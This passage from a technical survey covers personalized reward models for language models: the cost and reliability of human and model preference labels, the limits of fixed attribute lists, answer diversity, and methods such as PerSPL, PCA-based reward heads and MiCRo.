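| Helpfulness | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Correctness | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
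| Complexity | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

Some of the improvement is real, because the team settled ambiguous cases with the vendor, such as how to rate helpfulness when the prompt is unclear. Selection also explains some of it, because agreement on helpfulness has to rise if the team keeps the three raters whose scores are closest and then drops the answers on which helpfulness ratings still differ widely.

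Agreement also affects how many raters an attribute needs. If weighted kappa, κ, is a fair estimate of the reliability of one rating, the reliability of an average of R ratings is Rκ/(1 + (R − 1)κ), by the Spearman–Brown formula. With three raters, this is 0.92 for helpfulness and 0.69 for complexity. To reach 0.92, complexity would need about 15 raters per answer, or five times the labour, and verbosity would need about nine. So the two style attributes, on which users seem most likely to want opposite things, take more labour to measure well than helpfulness does.

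Wang and colleagues acknowledge that raters can disagree because their preferences differ, not only because they misunderstood the task. They chose the two-point limit as a compromise between keeping data and reducing noise. Treating a persistent dissenter as a poor annotator is reasonable for correctness but less so for helpfulness, since a long explanation may help one reader and hinder another. The vendor's checks remove both careless annotators and those with unusual tastes. Much of the money spent on HelpSteer2 therefore went toward reducing disagreement, some of which a personalized reward model could have used.

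The price p also depends on who can do the work. Wang and colleagues removed non-English prompts and prompts containing code because their annotators were not expected to read other languages and lacked programming expertise. Keeping those prompts would have meant hiring people with scarcer skills.

### Paying participants for their opinions

Kirk and colleagues did not need PRISM's participants to agree with one another, and gave them no guidelines on what makes an answer good. They paid participants £9 an hour, and the task took 70 minutes on average. That comes to £10.50 per person, about £15,750 for 1,500 people, or £0.23 for each of the 68,371 scored answers. These figures, calculated from the published rate, leave out the recruitment platform's fees, the cost of running 21 language models, and the researchers' time.

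The £0.23 is cheap partly because participants scored up to four answers side by side. It also covers the survey, the conversation and the written feedback. The cost per turn of conversation, in which a participant scored a set of competing answers, was about £0.58 across 27,172 turns.

Group labels need more people than this budget could pay for. Kirk and colleagues wanted samples that matched the census in age, ethnicity and gender, which the platform offered only for samples of at least 300 people. At £10.50 per person, one sample of that size costs £3,150. Recruiting 300 people for each of the 40 combined groups in the earlier example would cost £126,000, before anyone knew whether the categories predict preferences.

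Some groups are hard to recruit at any standard price. PRISM's recruitment platform offered matched samples only for the United Kingdom and the United States, and even these were somewhat skewed. For other countries, the team ran 33 separate studies. The two matched samples took at least 600 of the 1,500 places, leaving an average of at most 27 people for each of the 33 studies. If 27 people answer a yes-or-no question and split evenly, the 95% margin of error is about 19 percentage points. Participants mostly wrote their own prompts, so a researcher rarely has even 27 judgments of the same answer from one country. All participants spoke English, and the sample still leaned towards white, Western and educated people.

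### The price of one user's comparisons

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built a set of general-purpose reward models and had fewer than 20 trained annotators check part of the data. Each comparison took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70. The next table multiplies these ranges by the number of comparisons a user might make.

| Comparisons per user | Cost per user | Time per user | Cost for 1,000 users |
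|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1 to $7 | 2 to 50 minutes | $1,000 to $7,000 |
| 50 | $5 to $35 | 8 minutes to 4 hours | $5,000 to $35,000 |
| 200 | $20 to $140 | 33 minutes to 17 hours | $20,000 to $140,000 |

The true price of a personal preference could be lower, because Skywork's annotators had to check facts and run code, while someone stating a preference only has to read. It could also be higher, because some of the Skywork researchers annotated without pay, and a developer who wants 200 comparisons from one person has to keep them interested.

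At these prices, Community Alignment's 233,319 comparisons would cost about $23,000 to $163,000. This is an estimate based on the dataset's size, not the amount Meta paid. Each comparison in the dataset also involved reading four answers instead of two.

A research team can afford such sums, but a company with a million users would pay $5 million to $35 million for 50 comparisons from each, which is harder to justify when the benefit is uncertain. In the Reward Basis Decomposition experiments, personal weights gave no measurable benefit for Community Alignment annotators, who had a median of 225 comparisons each. That many comparisons would cost about $22 to $158 per person at Skywork's prices. Choosing better questions can reduce the cost. PReF did as well with 15 chosen questions as with more than 40 random ones, which would save at least $2.50 to $17.50 per user, but that comparison used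 only simulated judgments.

### Language models as cheaper annotators

In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that large sets of good attribute ratings are infeasible to collect, because a process as careful as HelpSteer2's is too demanding to scale up and ratings from language models reflect the models' biases. They therefore train one network on a small set of attribute ratings and a larger set of ordinary comparisons, so that the comparisons improve the attribute scores too.

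Language models keep getting better, and Liu and colleagues say that a model's label is often 10 to 100 times cheaper than a full human one. In a sample budget, they assume $0.50 for a human label and $0.05 for a label from models that have seen similar examples labelled by people. At those prices, $50,000 buys 100,000 human labels or a million model labels.

Whether the cheap labels are worth using depends on how often they are right. Liu and colleagues relabelled their human-verified comparisons in several ways and measured how well the new labels agreed with the original ones.

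| Who labels | Objective comparisons | Subjective comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 75% | 63% |
| Models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| Models with human curation and similar human-labelled examples | 93% | 84% |
| People without help from models | 81% | 76% |

Models alone did rather poorly on subjective comparisons, with 63% accuracy where guessing would give 50%. If their errors were random, a label with accuracy a would carry roughly (2a − 1)² as much information as a perfect one. At 63% this is 0.07, so a developer would need about 15 model labels to replace one perfect label. These would cost $0.74 at five cents each, which is more than the human label, but only $0.07 at half a cent each, which is less. On objective comparisons, where the accuracy is 75%, four labels would be enough under the same assumption.

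Random errors average out over many labels, but shared ones don't. If a model always favors warm, detailed responses, a million of its labels will contain the same bias. Liu and colleagues found that filtering data with models alone raised their reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human curation raised it by 2.3. They suspect this is partly because the models they used were limited, and today's models are considerably stronger. Greater ability should help most with mathematics, code and facts. It helps less with a particular person's taste, because the model still needs information about that person.

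Comparisons of whole datasets are less clear. Zhang and colleagues report that a small model trained on HelpSteer2's 20,000 human-rated answers did better than the same model trained on UltraFeedback's 240,000 GPT-rated answers. Liu and colleagues trained one reward model on each of many public datasets and found the opposite, with average scores of 68.8 for a version of UltraFeedback and 63.6 for HelpSteer2. The two teams used different benchmarks and base models, and the datasets also differ in size, prompts and answers, so neither result isolates the effect of human annotation.

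Another of Liu and colleagues' results is more relevant to reproducing the judgments of a particular population. One of their benchmarks consists of choices by visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models. Training on 100,000 earlier choices from the same website predicted these choices best, with 69.4% accuracy, compared with 65.5% for all the datasets combined. The Chatbot Arena data did badly on most of the other benchmarks, with an average of 61.7 over all seven. Similar prompts probably helped, but the result suggests that data from the right people can be more useful than a larger amount from elsewhere.

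None of these tests required a model to stand in for one person or one demographic group, and the evidence on whether models can do this is discouraging. Occhipinti and colleagues' demographic prompts made instruction-trained judges match Black annotators less well, and the judges in EVALUESTEER often failed to apply preferences stated in a profile. Liu and colleagues' "subjective" labels are not personal either. Their annotators followed a written guideline for each comparison and discarded pairs they couldn't decide, which the researchers say may miss minority preferences.

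How well a model can replace human annotators depends on the label. It can rate verbosity or complexity for everyone, because those attributes have definitions it can apply and people agree on them only moderately. For a group, it can draw on what its training data contain about that group, including stereotypes. For an individual, it can only guess until that person has made some choices or described what they want. The claim that labels are too expensive is therefore weakest for attributes, where model ratings are a practical option, and strongest for user identifiers.

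### Pseudo-labels from a shared pool

A reward model can also add to a user's few comparisons by labelling more answers itself. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) combines each user's comparisons with a large pool of single answers that have no labels or user identities. All users share the pool, so the answers need not come from a user's own conversations. For each user, the model identifies answers in the pool that the user would probably like.

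Each answer in the pool stands alone, so the model has to judge it by its own score rather than by how far it outscores another answer. Ordinary Bradley–Terry scores are unsuitable for this. Suppose the chosen and rejected answers to one prompt score 101 and 100, and those to another score 1 and 0. The model ranks both pairs correctly, but no single threshold separates the two chosen answers from the two rejected ones. PerSPL addresses this in four steps.

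1. It trains on the labelled comparisons with the usual loss plus a penalty proportional to ((r⁺ + r⁻)/2)², where r⁺ and r⁻ are the scores of the chosen and rejected answers. The penalty pulls the average score of each pair towards zero. Fully centred, both pairs in the example would score 0.5 and −0.5.
2. For each user, it fits a rising curve that converts a score into the estimated probability that an answer with that score was one the user chose.
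3. It applies the curve to answers from the pool. With a threshold of 0.8, it marks an answer as liked if the probability is above 0.8 and as disliked if it is below 0.2. It leaves out the rest.
4. It trains a fresh model on the real comparisons and these pseudo-labels together, keeping the centring penalty. It then refits each user's curve to the new scores, replaces the pseudo-labels and trains again.

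The same answer can get opposite pseudo-labels for two users, but a pseudo-label adds no new information about either user. It only extends the model's existing predictions to more answers. If the model inferred the wrong preferences from Carla's first few choices, the next round trains on that error. The threshold removes only low-confidence pseudo-labels.

Xu and colleagues tested PerSPL with simulated users on two datasets, including HelpSteer2, and with real people's choices on two others. It had the highest average accuracy of the methods tested on all four datasets. On Chatbot Arena, it predicted 83.0% of known users' choices and 81.0% of new users' choices, against 81.3% and 78.4% for LoRe. Each group had only 19 users, and the results varied by 2 to 3 points from run to run.

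Comparing the full method with a version that keeps the centring penalty but uses only the labelled comparisons shows what the pool contributes. The table gives the percentage of held-out choices predicted correctly. For Reddit summaries, the number is how many labelled comparisons each known user supplied.

| Data | Known users, no pool | Known users, with pool | New users, no pool | New users, with pool |
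|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, milder differences between users | 70.9 | 71.6 | 71.0 | 71.2 |
| HelpSteer2, sharper differences between users | 65.5 | 66.0 | 64.6 | 65.0 |
| Reddit summaries, 100 comparisons | 69.4 | 70.7 | 69.5 | 70.1 |
| Reddit summaries, 150 comparisons | 69.1 | 70.9 | 70.3 | 70.3 |

The pool raised accuracy by 0.5 to 1.8 points for known users and by at most 0.6 for new ones. It needs the centring step, without which it lowered known users' accuracy by 2.9 to 6.5 points. The pool should also resemble the labelled answers. In a test with simulated users and deliberately noisy labels, its benefit fell from 3.21 points to 0.66 when all its answers came from language models absent from the labelled data.

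These gains in accuracy are hard to convert into a number of labels saved. On Reddit, PerSPL with 100 comparisons per known user beat the version without a pool at 150. But the version without a pool did no better at 150 than at 100, so the result doesn't show that PerSPL saves 50 comparisons, which would cost $5 to $35 per user at Skywork's prices. The gains may also come from better shared directions instead of better personal weights, since the model learns both from the same data. One way to check would be to give each user someone else's pseudo-labels.

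On HelpSteer2, Xu and colleagues reversed a growing share of the labels, and PerSPL's lead over Meta Reward Modeling grew to 6.69 points when they reversed half. This is puzzling because labels that are wrong half the time contain no information about anyone's preferences, so learning those preferences better can't explain the lead.

PerSPL reduces the need for labels, but every user still has to supply some comparisons. MiCRo also still needs a small labelled set.

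### Effort and sensitive data

A product that asks its own users to compare answers doesn't pay them, but it takes up their time. Fifty comparisons at Skywork's speeds take between 8 minutes and 4 hours, and the user gets no benefit until afterwards. Researchers limit the effort in ways that affect the data. Wang and colleagues reduced the number of answers per prompt from four to two to reduce the raters' work. Kirk and colleagues told PRISM's language models to keep their answers to 50 words or fewer, partly to reduce fatigue and partly so that length would not distort the scores. Researchers can therefore learn little from PRISM about who prefers long answers, one of the most common examples of a personal preference.

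Some group labels are also legally sensitive. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, prohibits processing personal data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, or religious or philosophical beliefs, unless an exception applies. The same rule covers data about health, sex life and sexual orientation. One exception is the person's explicit consent for a specified purpose, which they can withdraw at any time. Another covers scientific research under a law that provides safeguards. Article 9 does not list age, gender or country of residence, though these are still personal data.

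To collect demographic labels carefully for PRISM, Kirk and colleagues obtained ethical approval and informed consent, let participants describe their religion and ethnicity in their own words, and offered "Prefer not to say" for every demographic question. They then had to sort the descriptions into categories by hand. A group-conditioned model has no label to use for anyone who declines to answer. User identifiers don't require demographic questions, but data protection law may still apply to them. A pseudonymous code is still personal data for a company that can link it to an account, and a preference vector may count as data that reveal political opinions if someone could infer the user's politics from it.

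## Why labels limit personalization to dimensions known in advance

A bigger budget buys more labels, but it doesn't help with a preference that the labels leave out. Shen and colleagues make this complaint about detailed attribute ratings, which they call "constrained by predefined attributes" as well as costly. The argument behind the complaint has three premises:

1. A reward model conditioned on a label can separate users only by distinctions that the label encodes.
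2. Designers cannot list in advance every distinction that matters to people.
3. People want different things on some of the distinctions left off the list.

The model will therefore serve some users poorly whatever their settings. Premise 1 follows from algebra, but the other two need evidence. The argument depends mostly on people disagreeing about something the labels don't cover. If everyone wanted the same thing there, a single shared score could supply it without personalization.

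### Two answers with equal ratings

Suppose someone asks whether coffee raises blood pressure. Answers A and B make the same claims at the same length, but only A cites its sources. The model rates answers on correctness and verbosity, and both get ratings of (4, 2). For a user with any weights w, the score gap is

w · s(A) − w · s(B) = w · (s(A) − s(B)) = w · (0, 0) = 0.

The Bradley–Terry model then gives each answer a probability of σ(0) = 0.5 of being preferred. A pharmacist who always wants sources and a reader who finds them distracting both get this prediction, and neither can change it by moving a slider. This holds for any number of attributes, as long as the two answers have equal ratings on all of them.

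A more flexible formula helps only partly. A neural network that takes the weights and the ratings as input would score A and B identically, because its inputs would be the same for both. Adding a shared term r₀(x, y), which depends on the answer itself, lets the model score A above B, but by the same amount for everyone. A network that takes the weights and the full answer as input could learn that people who care about correctness tend to like sources. That would separate some users indirectly, but two users with the same weights would still get the same scores.

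Predicted ratings rarely tie exactly, so a listed attribute can act as a rough proxy for an unlisted one. If citing sources raised A's predicted correctness by 0.2, a correctness weight of 11 would give a 90% prediction that the pharmacist prefers A, since 0.2 × 11 = 2.2. But on other questions, that weight would make correctness outweigh nearly everything else. The reader who dislikes citations would need a weight of −11, which would make the system rank answers with mistakes higher.

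HelpSteer2's five predicted ratings are linear functions of a vector h, so if h contains 4,096 numbers, it can change in at least 4,091 independent directions without changing any rating. Most of these directions probably don't correspond to anything a user would care about, but some might.

### What each kind of label fixes

The equal-ratings proof applies to attributes. Group labels and user identifiers have limits of their own, because each closes a different list.

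| Label | What the developer fixes before training | What stays open | What the model misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute ratings | The dimensions | The users, since anyone can set weights | A wish for sources, if nobody rated sources |
| Group label | The kinds of people | The dimensions, which the model learns from choices | Differences between members of one group |
| User identifier | The known people | The dimensions, which the model learns from choices | The tastes of anyone who arrives later |

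A model conditioned on country could learn that French annotators like responses with sources, even if no one had thought to rate responses on their sources. But if the pharmacist and the reader are both French, the model scores responses the same way for both. The list of categories is also incomplete. Kirk and colleagues didn't give PRISM's participants fixed options for ethnicity or religion because they thought no set of categories was complete enough for every culture.

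The limit to dimensions known in advance mostly doesn't apply to user identifiers. If the pharmacist has compared enough pairs that differ in their sources, the model can learn the preference without a name for it. But the methods that serve new users fix the dimensions once training ends. LoRe and PReF fit a new user's weights to K fixed directions, so two answers that match on all of them get equal scores for every new user. Nobody chose these directions by hand, but they may not cover something a new user cares about if it didn't affect the training users' choices.

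### Stated priorities and actual choices

PRISM can be used to test how well people set their own weights in advance. Before talking to any model, participants used a slider to rate how important it was that an AI system be factual, creative, safe and so on. After each conversation, they rated how much the same attributes had influenced their choice of the best answer. Kirk and colleagues found only weak correlations between the two sets of ratings.

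They suggest several explanations. People may struggle to state preferences in the abstract, or may give the answer they think a researcher wants. Someone may care about safety but find none of the answers safe, or never raise a topic on which safety matters. Someone may also set their usual priorities aside because an unusual model is interesting to talk to. A correlation may also be hard to detect because nearly everyone gave similarly high ratings. Participants gave factuality, fluency and helpfulness average importance ratings between 86 and 89 out of 100, with standard deviations of only 14 to 16, and their later ratings were clustered even closer to the top.

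The weak correlations are evidence against relying on sliders, even for listed attributes. They don't show that the list is incomplete. A developer can avoid the problem with sliders by fitting the weights to a user's choices.

The survey's free-text box is more relevant to whether the list of attributes is complete. In it, 332 of the 1,500 participants (22%) described other behaviours they wanted. Many of these comments overlapped with the listed attributes, but some participants asked for things the list lacked, such as help suited to dyslexia, respect for copyright, and answers that challenge the user's own opinions. Some requests conflicted. One person wanted a model that "is human-like", while another wanted one that "doesn't pretend to be human". One wanted sensitivity to an indigenous view, and another wanted Western cultural norms. These comments support the claims that designers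 miss things and that people disagree about what they miss, although a stated wish may not affect anyone's choices.

A complete list of relevant dimensions may also not exist. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) assumes that the relevant dimensions and their weights depend on context, so they can be inferred only after seeing the prompt and both answers. For example, sources may matter a lot in an answer about blood pressure but not at all in a birthday poem. This is an assumption in an idealized model, not an experimental result, but it fits PRISM's finding that general priorities don't predict particular choices well.

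### Preferences that researchers found in the data

Researchers can look for missing dimensions in the comparisons. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, developed a method for doing this without a predefined list of attributes. They applied it to seven datasets after removing questions with objectively correct answers.

1. They convert both answers in each pair into embeddings and subtract one from the other.
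2. They train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This is a network that has to reconstruct its input from a few active units. They use 32 units, with about four active for any one pair.
3. A language model reads five pairs on which a unit was strongly active and describes in a phrase how the answers differ. A second model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep it only if the results match the unit's activity better than chance would.
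4. A logistic regression estimates how each remaining feature affects people's choices, after controlling for length.

The first three steps use no choices. They find how the answers in a dataset differ, and therefore which preferences it can measure. The fourth step shows which preferences people expressed.

Several of the strongest preferences concern properties that are not among HelpSteer2's five attributes. In Chatbot Arena, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In Community Alignment, emphasizing environmental sustainability lowered it by 34. The examples suggest that annotators disliked hearing about sustainability when they had asked for something else, such as an outfit for a formal event. They were probably not objecting to sustainability itself, since three quarters of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A short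 description can therefore identify what people reacted to without explaining why.

Movva and colleagues used Community Alignment's annotator identifiers to find features on which people disagree. They let each feature's effect vary from person to person and estimated the spread. The most divisive feature by far was writing in paragraphs instead of bulleted lists. Its average effect was −0.37, with a standard deviation of 0.42 across annotators, so most people preferred lists but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Giving cultural or spiritual reflections in place of practical details had an average effect of −0.26 and a standard deviation of 0.21. If the effects follow a normal distribution, about 11% of annotators would favour such reflections. Preferences for reflections also varied with political views, and preferences for lists varied with age, gender and education.

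This is good evidence that people differ on unlisted dimensions, but weaker evidence that the differences matter much for predicting choices. When the researchers fitted a personal weight for paragraphs and lists, using up to 16 of an annotator's conversations, held-out AUC rose by at most 1.1%. AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen pair in which the first answer won a higher prediction than one in which it lost, so 0.5 is chance. A gain this small is easier to reconcile with the earlier finding that personal terms added nothing measurable on Community Alignment.

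Automatic discovery doesn't produce a complete list either. Movva and colleagues compared their method with Inverse Constitutional AI, which prompts a language model to propose principles that explain people's choices. They took each method's top ten features on each of five datasets, 50 per method. Of these, 43 from their method and 28 from Inverse Constitutional AI were statistically significant. When they put both sets in the same regression, 34 and 21 remained significant, so each method had found something the other had missed. Inverse Constitutional AI did not detect that Chatbot Arena's users favoured unsafe answers over refusals.

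### Adding attributes later

A developer who learns that some users want sources can add a rating for sources. For HelpSteer2, that would mean about 64,000 new ratings, many of which a language model could probably supply cheaply. The math allows this, so the limit is better described as a delay, since the model can't serve a preference until someone notices it.

A preference that the labels don't cover is harder to notice when people disagree. If half of all users favour the cited answer and the other half avoid it equally strongly, the pooled rate is 50%, the same as if nobody cared. A single user's record would be more informative. If the pharmacist chose the cited answer in 18 of 20 pairs with equal ratings, the probability of choosing it at least that often by chance would be about 1 in 5,000. The developer could then inspect those pairs to see what they had in common.

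Without user identifiers, a developer can discover missing attributes that most people like or dislike, but will tend to overlook those that divide people evenly, which are the most useful for personalization. Adding attributes later is therefore a good solution if the developer also records who made each choice.

### Criteria in plain language

Labels written in plain language don't seem to need a fixed list of dimensions, since a user can write "cite your sources". A model that reads this criterion can distinguish A from B even if nobody has ever rated sources. Premise 1 then matters little, because the label can encode any distinction the user can put into words.

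A written description can in principle cover any dimension, but in practice it covers only the preferences that a user notices and a model understands. Users have to know what they want and think to mention it, and PRISM's weak correlations suggest that they don't do this reliably. The model also has to apply the right part of the description, which the judges in EVALUESTEER often failed to do with long profiles. Shen and colleagues add that writing detailed criteria by hand is laborious.

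A system can reduce the user's work by proposing descriptions for the user to correct. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) starts from the problem that one choice has many possible explanations. A student who picks Brown University over Penn State probably likes small classes rather than names that come early in the alphabet, but nothing in an ordinary preference model favours the first explanation.

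The method asks a language model for reasons to choose each of two options, then to condense those reasons into 10 or 15 named dimensions. For films, one dimension runs from "Emotionally Neutral" to "Highly Emotional". The language model compares options on each dimension, and a regression finds the matching direction in an embedding. After a person makes a choice, the system displays what it would infer, for example that they love highly emotional films. The person can remove the statement or, in another version, change its strength. Training then pulls the person's weights towards the corrected statements.

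In experiments with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, a model restricted to the named dimensions predicted held-out choices better than one restricted to random directions. Participants' corrections could improve the predictions further. A short list of dimensions can evidently help when each person has made only a few choices, because it rules out implausible explanations.

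The list of dimensions is still fixed before the user sees it. The method projects the difference between two options onto the named directions and discards the rest, so a preference outside them has no effect on the score, as in the example about sources. A correction changes how much a listed dimension counts but does not add a new one. An obvious extension would be to let users write in a missing dimension, which the method's later steps could turn into a direction.

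### How many dimensions matter

Perhaps a complete list of dimensions is unnecessary because a few account for most of what people want. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, which applies sparse autoencoders to six datasets, reports that 5 to 10 concepts explain much of the preference signal. Movva and colleagues similarly found that their model, with about four active features per pair, achieved on average 67% of a fine-tuned reward model's improvement over chance. Increasing the number of units from 32 to 128 raised the number of distinct features in Community Alignment from 24 to 72 but did not improve predictions on average across the datasets.

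These results are a serious objection to the idea that a useful reward model needs hundreds of attributes. They apply less well to personalization, because they measure how well the features predict the pooled choices of all users. Directness scores highly on that test because most people like it. A feature that half the users like and half dislike scores zero, although it would be valuable in a model that distinguished the two groups.

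The short list also changes between datasets. Movva and colleagues found that most preferences were specific to a dataset, and that some reversed. Flippant jokes made answers more likely to be preferred on Reddit and in Chatbot Arena but less likely in HH-RLHF, an early Anthropic dataset. The features achieved 93% of the reward model's improvement over chance in Chatbot Arena but only 30% in HH-RLHF. A list that works for one product may therefore leave out many preferences that matter for another.

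Wojtowicz and colleagues report that their named dimensions capture 14% to 17% of the variation between options for moral dilemmas, films and wines, but only 6% for language models' answers. The 6% is 14% of what the best possible 15 directions would capture, so those directions would capture roughly 40%. This comparison probably makes the named dimensions look worse than they are, because it measures variation in the embedding rather than in preferences. It also pairs answers at random from the whole collection, so much of the variation is likely to come from differences in subject.

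Average accuracy can also hide a large benefit to a few people. Suppose 5% of users care about sources, the two answers differ in their sources in 10% of pairs, and a new attribute raises accuracy on those pairs from 50% to 90% for these users. Overall accuracy for these users rises by 4 percentage points, but the average over all users rises by only 0.2. A developer who adds attributes until the average stops improving noticeably would leave this one out. A few dimensions may well be enough for most users but still miss what matters to a minority.

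### Candidate answers that do not vary

Even a preference known in advance can be impossible to learn if the answers in the data never differ on it. Zhang and colleagues, who built Community Alignment, give the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the language model writes only secular replies, people's choices between them can't show who would have preferred a religious one.

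To find out how common this is, the team used two broad dimensions from research on the World Values Survey. One runs from secular-rational values, which emphasize reason and social change, to traditional and religious ones. The other runs from self-expression, meaning individual autonomy, to survival, meaning economic and physical security. The survey's 15,000 participants chose between a language model's default answer and three others selected to represent the two ends and the middle of a dimension. Preferences varied widely within all five countries.

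The language models varied much less than people did. When 21 models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their scores fell on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Only 41% of people's scores were at or above the models' lowest scores on both dimensions. Averaged across models, a set of four sampled answers contained at least one traditional answer 15% of the time and at least one survival answer 30% of the time. Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random the word choice is, did not reliably make the values more varied, because different words can express the same values.

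Sampling more answers is inefficient. If each answer independently had the same chance of being traditional, a 15% rate for sets of four would imply a chance of about 4% per answer, and a developer would need 23 answers to include a traditional one 60% of the time. Zhang and colleagues reached 60% with four answers by asking one model to write them all together and "represent diverse values", without naming any values. The rate for survival answers rose to 53%. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely.

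They then tested whether the added variety made preferences easier to learn. They prepared three sets of answers to PRISM's prompts: independent samples from one Llama model, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and answers that the Llama model wrote together for variety. A GPT-4o judge labelled the preferred answer in each pair according to one of the four values. The team used these labels to adapt models through examples in the prompt, supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization, and a form of reinforcement learning. The same judge then compared each adapted model's answers with the original model's.

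| Candidate answers | Result of fine-tuning towards a value |
|---|---|
| Independent samples from one model | Win rate close to chance |
| PRISM's original answers from 21 models | Win rate close to chance |
| Answers one model wrote together for variety | Win rate of about 70% to 90% |

The improvement extended to secular-rational and self-expression values, which the models already favoured. A model can't learn what distinguishes a secular answer from a religious one if all its examples are secular. The judge agreed with hand labels 86% of the time on the traditional dimension and 78% on the survival one, but it labelled all three datasets, so its errors are unlikely to explain such a large difference between them. The simulated preferences were simpler than a person's because each dataset consistently favoured one value.

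This limit applies to methods without attribute or group labels as well. Suppose a user's reward is θ · φ(x, y), where φ is an embedding and θ is the user's preference vector, and write δ for the difference between the embeddings of the two answers in a pair. Let v be the direction that represents religious content. If no pair in the data differs along v, then v · δ = 0 for every pair, and for any number c,

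(θ + cv) · δ = θ · δ + c(v · δ) = θ · δ.

A devout user with c = 5 and a user with c = −5 who dislikes religious language would therefore have the same probability of making each choice. No amount of data from such pairs can distinguish them, even with user identifiers. Methods that decompose comparisons or fit mixtures of hidden reward functions don't need an attribute list, but they learn from the same pairs. A trained model's value of c comes from its regularization penalty or its pretraining, and it starts to matter when a policy writes an answer with religious content.

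In the coffee example, the two answers differed in a way the ratings missed, so a model that read the answers directly could have learned the preference. Here the answers don't differ in the way the user cares about, so only new answers can help. PReF writes new pairs for each user, but it makes them differ along directions it has already learned.

A general request for variety doesn't produce every kind of variety. Movva and colleagues found that Community Alignment's answers differ mainly in topic and values and are fairly consistent in style, while PRISM's differ more in style, tone and willingness to answer. A developer can run the same analysis before paying people to choose between answers, since it needs only the answers themselves. If the answers don't vary in whether they cite sources, the developer can request some with sources and some without, but first has to think of sources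 as something people might care about.

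## Inferring preferences without attribute or group labels

If designers can't list every distinction in advance, a model might find them itself. Researchers have tried four ways: decomposing the differences between answers, fitting a mixture of hidden reward functions, compressing a person's choices into a vector, and having a language model describe the person in words. All four aim to avoid attribute ratings and demographic categories, but each still needs some supervision, meaning training information from people or other models.

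### Decomposing the differences between answers

*Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Decomposed Reward Models. The last layer of a reward model, called its head, scores an answer by multiplying the answer's embedding φ(x, y) by a vector w. This vector represents a preference as a direction in the embedding space, and the method finds many such directions at once.

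1. A pretrained model computes the embeddings of both answers in each comparison. The method subtracts the rejected answer's embedding from the chosen one's, which gives a vector z.
2. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the vectors z vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Each direction w_i serves as a head, with score w_i · φ(x, y).
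3. For a new user, the method calculates each head's log loss L_i on a few of that user's comparisons. It gives the head the weight k_i = exp(−L_i) / Σ_j exp(−L_j).
4. The weighted sum of the heads is the user's reward function.

Two heads with losses of 0.4 and 0.9 would have weights of 0.62 and 0.38. PCA does not determine whether more or less of a feature is better, so the method has to include both w_i and −w_i.

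People's choices have little effect on the directions PCA finds. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers turns z into −z but doesn't change the products zzᵀ that PCA works with. The choices matter only through the average of z, which PCA subtracts. The directions therefore describe how the answers differ, much like the features that Movva and colleagues extract before they look at any choices. This helps personalization because a feature that half of people like and half dislike doesn't cancel out.

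The case for using PCA to find preferences depends on the experiments, because the mathematical argument that Luo and colleagues also offer fails. They approximate 1 − σ(t) by ½ + ct for small t, and show that the best preference vector then satisfies Σw = (2λ/c)w, where Σ is the covariance matrix of z and λ > 0 is a penalty on the length of w. This is the eigenvector equation that principal components satisfy. However, c is −¼, so a nonzero solution would need a negative eigenvalue, which a covariance matrix cannot have.

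Directions were extracted from 550,000 comparisons and tested on Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR), Pitis and colleagues' dataset of reversible criteria. Each of five criteria, such as humour or scientific rigour, was treated as a separate user, with five comparisons used to determine the weights. The table gives the percentage of choices predicted correctly with embeddings from two pretrained reward models.

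| Heads | Gemma, 2 billion parameters | Llama, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One trained head | 71.4 | 84.4 |
| 100 random heads, uniform | 84.8 | 82.3 |
| 100 random heads, Gaussian | 77.1 | 87.5 |
| First 100 principal components | 90.0 | 93.1 |

The random heads show that, with Gemma, up to 13 of the 19 points gained over the single head come from the five comparisons alone. The principal components still beat the better set of random heads by 5 to 6 points with both models. But each "user" applies one criterion to every answer, which makes their preferences much easier to learn than a person's. Results were also unstable with only three comparisons.

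### A mixture of hidden reward functions

In MiCRo, Shen and colleagues put K heads, one for each hidden group, on a reward model with 3 billion parameters, which stays unchanged, and add a small network called a router. The router reads the prompt x and outputs weights f_1(x), …, f_K(x) that sum to 1. The first stage trains the heads and the router on plain comparisons by minimizing

L = −(1/n) Σ_i ln Σ_k f_k(x_i) σ(r_k(x_i, y_i⁺) − r_k(x_i, y_i⁻)) + (α/n) Σ_i Σ_k f_k(x_i) ln f_k(x_i),

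where y_i⁺ and y_i⁻ are the chosen and rejected answers in comparison i. The first term averages the heads' probabilities and takes the log loss of the result. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the average is the familiar 0.66. The second term, with α = 0.5, is smallest when the weights are equal, which discourages the router from giving everything to one head.

The second stage teaches the router what a particular user wants. It uses comparisons labelled with a context c, a sentence such as a request for an expansive and detailed response. If head k gave the recorded choice the probability p_k, its loss is L_k = −ln p_k, and its new target weight is

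ω_k = f_k(x, c) exp(−L_k/τ) / Σ_j f_j(x, c) exp(−L_j/τ).

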